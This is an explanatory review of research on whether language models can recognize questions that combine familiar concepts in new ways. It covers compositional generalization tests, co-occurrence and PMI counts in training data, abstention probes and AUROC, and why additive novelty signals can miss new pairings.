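# Can language models recognize new combinations of familiar concepts?

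## Unfamiliar topics and new combinations of familiar concepts

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Developers train it further to hold a conversation, producing a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. People ask chatbots almost anything, including questions that nothing in the training text helps answer, and the models often give a fluent answer anyway. Researchers call such unsupported answers hallucinations. A model could avoid some of them by detecting when a question goes beyond what it learned.

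A question can be new to a model because it names something unfamiliar or because it combines familiar concepts in a new way. "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" is the first kind, since Wilson Brown does not exist. "How does stamp collecting affect recovery from a knee replacement?" is the second. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Wilson Brown's name in *Do I Know This Entity?* to test Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They found one pattern in the models' internal activity (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) that appeared almost only with names the model could recall facts about, and another that appeared almost only with names it could not recall facts about. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "known" pattern led it to invent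 facts about Wilson Brown.

Checking whether a model is familiar with each concept does not show whether it can recognize a new combination of them. Stamp collecting and knee replacements would both pass as familiar, but the training text probably contains nothing that connects them.

The line between the two is a little less clear than these examples suggest, because a name is itself a combination of words. Gemma's "unknown" pattern also appeared on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", each one word away from a famous film or song. *PhantomBench* (2026) builds a whole test from such names by joining words or fragments from real terms and dropping any result that appears in a web-scale collection of text. But these phrases are presented as names of particular things that do not exist, so they are unfamiliar topics made of familiar words. A *new combination* is a question whose concepts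 are each common in the training data but never or almost never appear there in the combination the question uses.

### Three kinds of new combination

Few people have probably written about whether a cello would fit inside a washing machine, but the answer follows from the sizes of the two objects. This is an *answerable combination*, meaning that the answer follows from what the model knows about the parts, and the model should give it. Many two-hop questions, which chain two facts together, work the same way. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses the example of the birth year of the author of *1984*, which anyone can work out if they know that George Orwell wrote the book and when he was born.

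Suppose doctors have prescribed each of two drugs for decades, but nobody has studied them together. A patient asks what will happen if she takes both. The question makes sense, and what pharmacologists know about each drug may narrow the answer. If the same liver enzyme clears both, for instance, one may raise the other's level in the blood. But nobody has measured the size of the joint effect. This is an *undetermined combination*, and the model should either abstain or give the partial answer and say plainly that the rest is unknown.

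Undetermined combinations differ from questions that merely leave something out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The owner can fix that by weighing the dog, but rewording a question about an undetermined combination won't supply the missing drug trial.

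How precise an answer the user wants also matters. Probably nobody has run a trial of stamp collecting after knee surgery, but common knowledge about both makes it reasonable to answer that the surgery would hardly interfere with the hobby. If a model gave an exact number of days before the patient could resume, it would be making the number up.

An *invalid combination* has no meaning or no admissible answer, even though each part makes sense on its own. An example is "What is the viscosity of our sales pipeline?" Viscosity is a property of fluids, and a sales pipeline is a list of deals that a company hopes to close, so no measurement could be right. The model should challenge the question. Benchmarks of nonsense questions, such as the one Arena describes, consist of cases like this.

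Whether a combination of concepts is invalid or merely odd can depend on context. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) took 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly impossible or meaningless English and asked people to rate how much sense each one made. Raters found only 45.5% purely nonsensical, and the figure fell to 24.5% after language models had written a short context for each sentence. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from the bottom of the seven-point scale to a six when the context described lightning that made the painted objects seem to move. No generated context made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin." The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is plausible that context makes fewer sentences seem nonsensical. A sales manager might well use "viscosity" as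 a metaphor for how slowly deals move, so a good challenge includes asking what the user means.

These three kinds explain why a model shouldn't abstain just because a combination is new. The cello, the two drugs and the viscous pipeline may all be equally new to a model, and a perfect detector of newness would flag all three, but the model should answer the first, hedge on the second and object to the third. New combinations are also common. *CompoST* (2025), a test of how models interpret questions, uses the linguistic term "productivity" for the ability to understand complex expressions that one has never met before. People rely on this ability constantly, so a chatbot that declined every new combination would be close to useless.

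### What existing research measures

*Compositional generalization* is the ability to handle new combinations of parts correctly after learning only the parts and other combinations of them. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) defined a precise test of this ability in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the parts atoms and the ways of joining them compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which joins familiar atoms in a new compound.

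To make the test hard, they split a dataset so that atoms are about equally frequent in the training and test sets while compounds differ as much as possible. They measured the distance between the two sets as 1 minus the sum, over all items, of p^α × q^(1−α), where p is an item's share of the training data and q is its share of the test data. The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have nothing in common. For compounds they set α to 0.1, which is small enough that it matters mainly whether a compound occurred in training, not how often. The three network designs they tried scored worse as the compound distance grew.

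Such a test measures only accuracy, so a wrong answer counts as an error whether the model expresses confidence or doubt. The dataset of Keysers and colleagues also leaves out the combinations that a model would be right to doubt. Their generator discarded any candidate question for which the underlying database, Freebase, held no matching entities, and further rules filtered out unnatural questions. They did not keep track of those rules because they did not require a model to identify such questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) keeps the basic design, in which training and test combinations never overlap. This is easy to guarantee for a small artificial dataset but, as *CompoST* points out, much harder for a commercial model's training text.

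*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing whether models are aware that a combination is new. Each prompt contained examples of several simple tasks, along with a few examples of a task that combined them. Models generally did not recognize the composition or match the simple examples to its steps. However, recognizing how a task breaks into parts is different from recognizing that the combination is new.

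*Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding whether an input differs from the data a model was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), reports that most of the work targets new classes. In a typical test, researchers train an image classifier on one collection of pictures and check whether it can reject pictures from an unrelated collection that shares no labels with the first. A new combination of familiar concepts doesn't meet that condition, because all of its parts occurred in training.

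Work on text follows the same pattern. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a toolkit for building text classifiers, tests detection on classes held out from training, text from a different dataset, and gibberish. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar range, from near cases such as an unseen breed of dog to far ones such as a vehicle among animals. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of detection with a model's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but describes the inputs as deviating significantly from training.

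Yang and colleagues mention another definition that suits new combinations better, under which detection should pick out inputs that a model cannot or is not meant to generalize to. An answerable combination would then not be an outlier, however rare it was.

A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) represents each piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that ask for the same thing in different words. The knowledge is safely inside the boundary if the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold for every wording tested. If the probability passes the threshold for only some wordings, the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it reliably. If it passes for none of them, that model lacks the knowledge. A final category covers what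 no human knows.

An undetermined combination could fall into that last category. But the scheme classifies pieces of knowledge one at a time, and it has no rule for deciding whether the joint effect of two drugs is inside the boundary when a model knows about each drug separately. Work on entities, such as the Gemma experiments, has the same limitation.

### Abstention, probes and AUROC

*Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, and pointing out that part of the question has no answer as abstention. Their six scenarios in which a model should abstain include unknown answers, false premises and missing context. These scenarios overlap with undetermined and invalid combinations, but none is defined by whether a combination is new. Abstention also differs from refusing for safety reasons, and *Know2Guess*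 (2026) has models choose between separate labels for the two.

Training a model to abstain can cause *over-refusal*, which is abstaining on questions that the model could and should have answered. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model to decline what it does not know can leave it too cautious, or still hallucinating. *Specificity*, a related measure, is the share of questions outside the abstention target that a model still answers.

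Researchers usually study a model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier they train to read some property from the model's internal numbers. They often grade the probe by *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose a probe scores five questions, each a new combination of familiar concepts, on how likely they are to be undetermined. Two are undetermined and score 0.9 and 0.4. Three are answerable and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each undetermined question with each answerable one makes six pairs, and the undetermined question has the higher score in five of them. The AUROC is that fraction, 5/6, or about 0.83.

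A working system also needs a cutoff above which it abstains. With a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly abstains on the question rated 0.9, but it also abstains on the one rated 0.6, which is an over-refusal, and answers the undetermined question rated 0.4. Its specificity is two in three. If the developer lowers the cutoff to 0.35, the system abstains on both undetermined questions and makes the same single over-refusal. The AUROC is 0.83 at either cutoff, so a good AUROC does not guarantee that the system abstains on the right questions.

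### Four things a study might show

A study might show that a model fails on new combinations, that its internal activity differs on them, that it identifies the problem when asked, or that it declines to answer without being prompted. Only the last protects a user who doesn't suspect a problem, and evidence for any one of the four is weak evidence for the others. The clearest examples where some of these hold and others don't come from unanswerable and faulty questions in general, so they don't establish what happens on new combinations.

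*Adversarial Concept Search* predicts a model's errors on two-hop questions from the model's internal representations of the separate steps. Researchers can therefore predict some failures even when the model's answers express no uncertainty.

Differences in internal activity can be large and still hard to interpret. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained probes on five open models to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while the models' confidence in their own answers reached only 0.54 to 0.67. Confidence often distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it barely distinguished wrong answers from attempts at unanswerable questions. Much of the signal was available in the vocabulary, since a control classifier that saw only which words each question contained scored 0.87. On real users' questions, some of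 which rested on false assumptions, the word-based classifier dropped to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. The probes kept about the same lead, but with fewer clues in the vocabulary they were only moderately good at the task.

Models can be much more likely to point out a flaw in a question when asked whether it has one than when simply asked to answer it. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with flaws such as contradictions or missing conditions and tested four models that are now well behind the leading ones. The models identified 75% to 95% of the flawed questions when asked whether a question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, but pointed out the problem in 10% to 35% when simply asked for an answer.

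Some of that gap may come from the prompt. All 1,000 test questions were faulty, so a model that answered "yes, there is an issue" every time would have scored 100%. Wagner found the same problem with ordinary questions. Telling a model to check premises made it challenge sound ones as well as false ones, with 57% false challenges. A test must also include good combinations to show that a model can recognize bad ones when asked.

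Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the gap between models' internal signals and their behavior more directly. Just before a model produced its first word, they measured the difference between its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention. Across ten models and three benchmarks, this difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the models that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

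Any such signal might not carry over to new combinations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that signals for missing information transfer between datasets that share a reason for abstaining, but telling the different reasons apart remains unresolved. Its datasets cover facts missing from a question, facts missing from a passage and questions that nobody can answer. A probe that works on a passage with a sentence removed may not work on a question about two drugs that no one has studied together.

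## Measuring how new a combination is against training text

Before testing whether a model recognizes that a combination is new, a researcher has to establish that it is new. The usual method is to count the training documents that mention both concepts and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

### Expected counts and pointwise mutual information

Suppose the training text consists of a billion documents. One concept appears in 1,000,000 of them, or one in every thousand, and another appears in 100,000. If the two concepts were unrelated, about one in a thousand of those 100,000 documents, or 100, would also mention the first concept. Chance alone would almost never reduce that number to zero, so finding no documents with both would be strong evidence that the concepts appear together less often than unrelated concepts would.

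If two concepts each appear in 1,000 documents, the expected number of documents containing both is 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.001. A count of zero is normal for such a pair, so it is uninformative. This is one reason to reserve the term "new combination" for concepts that are each common.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) puts the same comparison on a logarithmic scale:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

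Here P(x) is the share of documents that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The fraction equals the observed number of documents containing both, divided by the expected number. If the two common concepts above appeared together in 100 documents, their PMI would be 0. It would be 3 for 800 documents and −2 for 25.

PMI has no finite value for concepts that never appear together, because it would require the logarithm of zero, so researchers have to drop those pairs or adjust the counts. If the two rare concepts appeared together just once by accident, their PMI would be about 10, which looks like a very strong association, so it helps to know the expected count as well.

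Two concepts can also appear in the same document without anyone combining them. A magazine for retired people might carry an article on stamp collecting and an advertisement for a knee clinic without relating the two. Counting only within paragraphs excludes some of these chance pairings, but it also misses connections that a writer makes across several pages. A zero count for two common concepts is good evidence that their combination is new, but a positive count is much weaker evidence that someone has already combined them.

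Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, used PMI to check the novelty of noun phrases such as "apple on a toothpick". They took the phrases from sentences that compare one thing to another and excluded any found in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. In the Google Books collection, the phrases had an average PMI of −1.03, compared with 5.78 for two-word concepts from ConceptNet. Relative to chance, the words in a typical phrase appeared together about half as often, and those in a typical ConceptNet concept about 55 times as often.

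This shows that the phrases are unusual, but not that they were new to the models tested. Google Books is not those models' training text, and somebody had written each phrase at least once. The average also leaves out the phrases that never occurred in Google Books, which may have been the newest.

Song and colleagues then asked six models, all now well behind the leading ones, about properties that appear or vanish when concepts combine. For example, an apple on a toothpick is unstable, though neither apples nor toothpicks are known for being unstable, and a rotten apple is no longer crisp. Another language model rated how well each proposed property fitted the phrase and how well it fitted the separate words.

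With a plain prompt, the models' "new" properties scored 79 to 83 for fitting the phrase but also 37 to 47 for fitting its parts, which means many of them were not very new. The models did better on vanishing properties, which scored 63 to 78 for fitting the parts and only 8 to 18 for fitting the phrase. The hardest task was inventing a phrase with a given new property. Five models scored between 20 and 25 for how strongly the property emerged from the combination, and OpenAI's o1 scored 40.5. People can picture the apple and see that it would fall, so most of these combinations are answerable. The scores measure how well models interpret unusual phrases, and nobody asked the models whether they found the phrases unusual.

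### Keeping the parts alike while the combinations differ

A researcher who controls the training set can do better than estimating what chance would produce. Keysers and colleagues applied their distance formula to both atoms and compounds, with different exponents (p and q are again an item's shares of the training and test sets):

Atom divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.5 × q^0.5

Compound divergence = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

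Because of its exponents, the atom formula penalizes mismatched proportions much more than the compound formula does. A compound that makes up half of both the test set and the training set adds 0.5 to the sum in either formula. If its training share falls to 1%, it still adds 0.34 under the compound formula but only 0.07 under the atom formula. If it never occurs in training, it adds nothing under either.

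If the test set in the earlier Christopher Nolan example also includes "Who produced Inception?", each verb, name and question pattern occurs once in each set, so the atom divergence is 0, the minimum. Training pairs "direct" with Inception and "produce" with Goldfinger, and the test set swaps the two films. If the compounds are verb-film pairs, the sets therefore have none in common, and the compound divergence is 1, the maximum.

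Keysers and colleagues did this at scale with Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset of 239,357 English questions, each with a matching database query. A program built every question from a list of rules, so its parts could be tracked exactly. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. The researchers looked for splits with the largest compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The three splits they chose had compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71.

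Simpler ways of making a test set "new" produced much less compound divergence. Holding out whole question patterns, so that no pattern in the test set had occurred in training, gave a divergence of only 0.005, because almost all the smaller combinations inside those patterns were familiar. How new a question is therefore depends on the size of the pieces a researcher compares.

Compound divergence describes a whole test set. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) proposed a rule for individual test items. Their models translated sentences into short computer programs, which can be drawn as trees with each function above its inputs. A *local structure* is a small group of connected points in the tree, such as a function and one of its inputs, or two inputs side by side. Under their rule, an item is hard if its program contains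 a local structure that never occurred in training.

They allowed one exception. An unseen structure may still be easy if training included a structure that differs by a single symbol, and the two symbols usually appear in similar surroundings. A model that has never seen "exists" in some position might cope if it has seen "all" and "some" there. The full score is:

Easiness of an item = the minimum, over its local structures, of the similarity to the closest structure in training

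Taking the minimum means that one strange join is enough to make an item hard, however familiar the rest of it is.

Bogin and colleagues tested the rule on five datasets with four small language models they had trained on the task. Using the best structure size for each dataset, the rule predicted which items most of the models would get right with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93. Fixing the size at four nodes made little difference (0.78 to 0.92). Program length predicted almost nothing (0.43 to 0.55). A version of the rule based on unseen pairs of neighboring symbols in the written-out program, rather than on the tree, scored 0.52 to 0.89.

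The models also tended to fail on the same items. All four were right or all four were wrong on 75% to 87% of items, compared with the 16% to 57% expected if their errors were independent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in how an item related to the training set, and someone with access to both could predict many failures without running the model. But every item had a correct program, so we can't use the rule to determine when a model would be right to abstain. The rule is also based on small models and narrow formal languages, and may not hold for a chatbot.

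### Does co-occurrence predict accuracy?

Researchers can ask the same question about an ordinary language model only if its training text is public. Many use OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of OLMo's training data. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appeared in the same stretch of text.

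They compared these counts with how simply the model stored each type of fact. For some types, a single linear formula can turn the model's internal representation of any subject into that of the right answer. The formula's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subjects appeared and 0.59 for how often the answers did. In the larger OLMo model, a good formula usually existed once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In the smaller one, the threshold was about 4,000. The models also recalled types of fact with good formulas more accurately. These correlations can't prove that appearing together caused the results, but they suggest that a model can learn the subject and the answer well without learning the connection between them.

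*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each sentence as a model writes it, using zero counts as a warning. If a sentence links two names that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in OLMo-2's four-trillion-token training text, the system looks up documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one case, the model wrote that the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski was "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occurred together, and the search led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

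On two sets of questions that each require several facts, the system scored 5 to 12 points higher for exactly correct answers than the best competing method. For the smallest OLMo-2 model on one of the sets, removing the check on pairs lowered the score by 5.1 points, and removing a separate check for rare names lowered it by 2.5.

A name as rare as "Anna Żuławski" has such a low expected count that a zero would normally be uninformative. The zero was useful here because the system was testing a claimed fact. Documents that mention a director's mother will often mention the director, so a true pair should appear together far more often than by chance. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cello and a washing machine, because even a correct answer may connect things that nobody has written about together.

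In a sample of wrong answers, the pair check caught only about half of the false sentences. In 59% to 68% of those it missed, the two names did occur together, but in a different relation from the one the model had claimed. Min and colleagues suggest that a model could also use counts of how often names occur together to decide when to decline a question, but they tested using the counts only for looking things up.

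A model that declined whenever the count was zero would refuse many questions it could answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test from questions with a count of zero, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain actor was born. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and kept a question only if no document contained both a known name for its subject and a known name for its answer. This left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidates.

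In an older set of two-hop questions, 85% of the subject-answer pairs occurred together in OLMo's training text, so a model might have known the answer without combining anything. Scores on a comparable set without the safeguards were about three times as high. When OpenAI's GPT-4o knew both of the separate facts behind a filtered question, it answered correctly 7.6% of the time if it had to answer at once and 92.8% of the time if it could write out its steps. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result still shows that a pair's absence from training text is a poor reason for a model to abstain when it can reason from one fact to the next.

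Studies of images have reached conflicting conclusions about how much unusual pairings matter. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing a main object with a second object, and tested whether CLIP could identify the main one. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI in the training captions than for the 5% with the highest. Using a much larger version of CLIP barely narrowed the gap. When they instead pasted a small picture of a second object into real photographs, the gap was 10 points.

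They found the same trend in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when a question's concepts often occurred together, whether or not "yes" was correct.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on real photographs whose combinations of objects never occurred in its training data. Given a caption, CLIP found the right photograph about as often as it did for known combinations. How often the individual objects appeared in the training data predicted its success.

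The difference in task could explain much of the disagreement. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the top ten, and recognizing one distinctive object might be enough for that. They also counted a photograph of three objects as new if all three had never appeared together, even if every pair had. Some of the CLIP models were trained on only about three million images, where two objects that each appear in 1,000 images would appear together 0.3 times by chance, so many of the zero counts may be due to chance. Qu and Xie's measure corrects for how common each object is, so their result is better evidence that the pairing itself matters.

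### What counting misses

The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't run these counts on it, but a public collection can serve as a substitute. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's training text to check other companies' models, and this improved GPT-5-chat's score by 8.7 points over the best alternative on one set of questions, which suggests that large collections of web text overlap a great deal. However, a substitute can't prove that a combination was new to a closed model, because a pair that is missing from the public web may still occur in licensed books or in text that a company generated for training.

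Even with the right text, a search for an exact string can miss an idea that the text expresses in other words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that 41% of key phrases from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 55% from NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, never occur in a model's training text. One of the missing phrases was "ubuntu project founder", although plenty of web pages must name Ubuntu's founder.

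The same gap exists in what models write. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, changed how a model picks its words to favor less likely ones. The number of four-token sequences absent from OLMo-2's training text roughly doubled, but the ideas showed no detectable change. This was a small study by an independent researcher, but its result fits with a larger study it cites by Saakyan and colleagues. In that study, experts judged about 91% of the expressions with the newest wording not to be creative.

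Paraphrase causes the opposite error, because a search for exact words can miss an idea expressed in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared meanings to find reworded copies of programming test problems in OLMo's training data. Most of the test problems had at least one such copy, and the standard filters for removing test questions from training data caught few of these copies. A word search could easily miss a passing remark about two concepts if those filters can miss reworded copies of whole problems.

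Better matching can reduce this error. A search for "New York City" misses "NYC", so Yang, Kassner and colleagues included alternative names in their check. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training text, also counts indirect mentions, such as a pronoun that refers to someone named earlier. But its text contains only 3.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many as OLMo-2's. And more general concepts, such as "recovery from surgery", have no fixed list of names to search for.

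*CompoST* concludes that even with open models such as OLMo, researchers can hardly verify that an expression is new beyond checking for exact matches. Its tests instead measure how far a question goes beyond the examples that researchers supplied to the model. As that distance grew, F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09. These tests don't control for what the model had read before. To know which combinations a model has never seen, researchers have to train it from scratch on text they wrote themselves, such as biographies of invented people.

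## Why a signal for strange topics can miss strange combinations

A model can't look up counts in its training text while it answers a question, so any warning that the question is new has to come from the question itself. The simplest warning signal gives each concept a score for how unfamiliar it is and adds the scores:

Newness(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

Suppose the training text discusses how running affects loneliness and recovery from a knee replacement, and how stamp collecting affects loneliness, but never how stamp collecting affects recovery from a knee replacement. With the made-up scores in brackets, the totals are:

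| | Loneliness (2) | Knee replacement (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Running (1)** | 3 | 2 |
| **Stamp collecting (3)** | 5 | 4 (never in training) |

The new pair scores 4, below the 5 for stamp collecting and loneliness, so any cutoff low enough to flag the new pair also flags that familiar one. The other three cells always determine the fourth, here 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. With other numbers the new pair might score highest, but only because its parts were less familiar. Its score would be the same if the training text had discussed the pair a thousand times.

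### What the score leaves out

The missing piece is an *interaction term*, a quantity that depends on the pair and not just on each part. PMI, the measure of how much more often two concepts appear together than chance predicts, is one example. Rearranging its definition gives:

−log₂ P(x, y) = −log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(y) − PMI(x, y)

The left side measures how surprising the pair is. The first two terms on the right form an additive score, and the PMI is the interaction term. Some detectors include an interaction term explicitly. For example, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "compositional consistency score" for images.

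It is less clear where a model would get an interaction term for a pair it has never met. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict an answer from a new input's similarity to the training inputs. They assumed that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. For a pair from the training data, the output can then be written as

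f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

They proved that the last term drops out for a new pair, leaving the sum of the parts. The model can fit any training set, however irregular, and still be purely additive on every new pair.

But the missing term could itself be a signal. Suppose a model learns to output 1 for every training pair by adding 0.3 for each part and 0.4 for the pair. A new pair of familiar parts would then score only 0.6. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a similar effect "memorization leak" and treat it as a flaw, because partly memorizing the training pairs makes a model less accurate on new ones. The effect might still help detect new combinations, although newness alone isn't enough to decide which questions to answer.

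An additive score for validity can wrongly accept a strange combination. Honey has a viscosity and a value, and a sales pipeline has a value. If each of those three valid combinations scores 1, the viscosity of a sales pipeline scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it counts as valid too.

The same arithmetic can also give the right answer. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, consider a training set of bird photographs with landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. If the labels for each combination are written as a row of zeros and ones, the row for the missing combination is landbird-on-land minus landbird-on-water plus waterbird-on-water. They proved that if each label contributes a separate term to a formula for how likely a photograph is, a model that is right about the training combinations is also right about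 every combination this kind of arithmetic can produce from them. It is not possible to guarantee more than that.

With two labels, the arithmetic extends to a new pair whenever a chain of known pairs connects its parts. For example, loneliness and running connect stamp collecting to knee replacements. Web text probably contains such a chain for almost any two common concepts, so nearly every new combination would pass this test. It is harder to know whether the effects are separate, and they may not be for two drugs that share a liver enzyme.

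### One mechanism for good and bad inferences

Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It can reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may conclude that Raul codes in Java, which is a hallucination. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that both conclusions come from a single mechanism, out-of-context reasoning, in which the model connects separate facts from training rather than facts in the prompt.

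Researchers fine-tuned five open models, all now well behind the leading ones, on facts about invented people. Every person had a first fact, such as a city, but only a fifth had the matching second fact, such as a language. They then tested the models on the missing second facts and recorded the rank each model gave the expected answer, where 0 is first place.

When the cities and languages matched the real world, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. The other four associations were arbitrary, such as professions with colors, sports with music, or cities with the wrong languages. Their average ranks ran from 0.15 to 4.55. Each association had five possible second facts, so a model that ranked those five first, but in random order, would average 2. Of the 20 results for arbitrary associations, 17 were below 2 and half were below 1. Four people with both facts were enough for a model to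 learn each pairing.

The word "hallucination" is a little harsh here. Every training example and the answer key followed the arbitrary rule, so a person who knew nothing else would have made the same guess. The good and bad cases differ because living in Paris makes someone likely to speak French but has little to do with whether they code in Java. Sentences about Alice and Raul don't contain that fact about the world.

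To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer (the type of network behind most chatbots) with a single layer. It learned facts about 80 subjects in 20 groups of four. In each group, the training data included both facts for one subject and only the first fact for the other three. The model stored its associations in a grid of numbers, with a column for each subject and a row for each answer. One version stored the grid directly, and the other stored it as the product of two smaller pieces, as transformers normally do. Both versions can represent the same grids and learned the training facts perfectly, but only the product version filled in the missing facts.

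A simplified grid for Alice and Raul shows why:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives in Paris** | 1 | 1 |
| **Codes in Java** | 1 | x |

Training determines three of the numbers but leaves x open. The researchers proved that training pushes the direct version toward the grid with the smallest sum of squares. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul and Java. Training pushes the product version toward the grid with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure that tends to be low when the columns repeat one another. For this grid,

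Nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Copying Alice's column is therefore the "simplest" solution, and Raul gets Java.

For the full task, they derived a lower bound on the margin by which the expected answer beats any other:

Margin ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of subjects per group with both facts in training, and m_test is the number with only the first fact in training. When m_train is 1 and m_test is 3, the bound is about 0.58, while facts from training have a margin of at least 1 on the same scale. The bound is positive whenever m_train is at least 1, and it does not depend on whether the association is causal. The proof assumes a fixed attention pattern and a single layer, so it shows how a transformer can learn such associations but not that large models always learn them this way.

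### Does a shared mechanism leave no internal mark?

If a model reaches "Raul speaks French" and "Raul codes in Java" in the same way, it may have no internal mark that distinguishes the sound inference from the unsound one, which would be a serious problem for any probe. The theorem doesn't establish this for large models, because it describes a one-layer model trained only on these facts, while a large model has also been trained on a great deal of text about cities, languages and programming. In the experiments on large models, the real association was easier to learn than the arbitrary ones, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it agreed with what the models had already learned. Something inside the models therefore differed between the two cases, although it might not be easy to detect or affect whether they answer.

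In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the detection step more directly. They trained small models on profiles of invented people and varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a birthplace. They tried to detect made-up answers about other invented people, using measures of the model's confidence and probes of its internal activity. Some methods worked well when surnames predicted nothing, but most did badly when a surname determined the fact 90% of the time. Fine-tuning the models to say "I don't know" about unknown people also became less effective, and larger models did no better.

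The researchers built every full name from shared sets of first, middle and last names, so the unknown people were new combinations of mostly familiar names. Because the results were good when surnames were uninformative, the models evidently kept some trace of which combinations they had seen, but this trace became hard to detect when one part of the name strongly suggested an answer. This resembles *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common association crowds out a rarer one.

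Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified models. When a shortcut predicts the answer 99% of the time, the model's confidence on unseen inputs approaches 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower cutoff won't catch its errors. In two open models answering real trivia questions, most detectors were barely better than guessing when the names in the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia article. Strong associations clearly make confidence a poor guide. The weak probe results are less conclusive, because a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one would find.

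### Which combinations does training data support?

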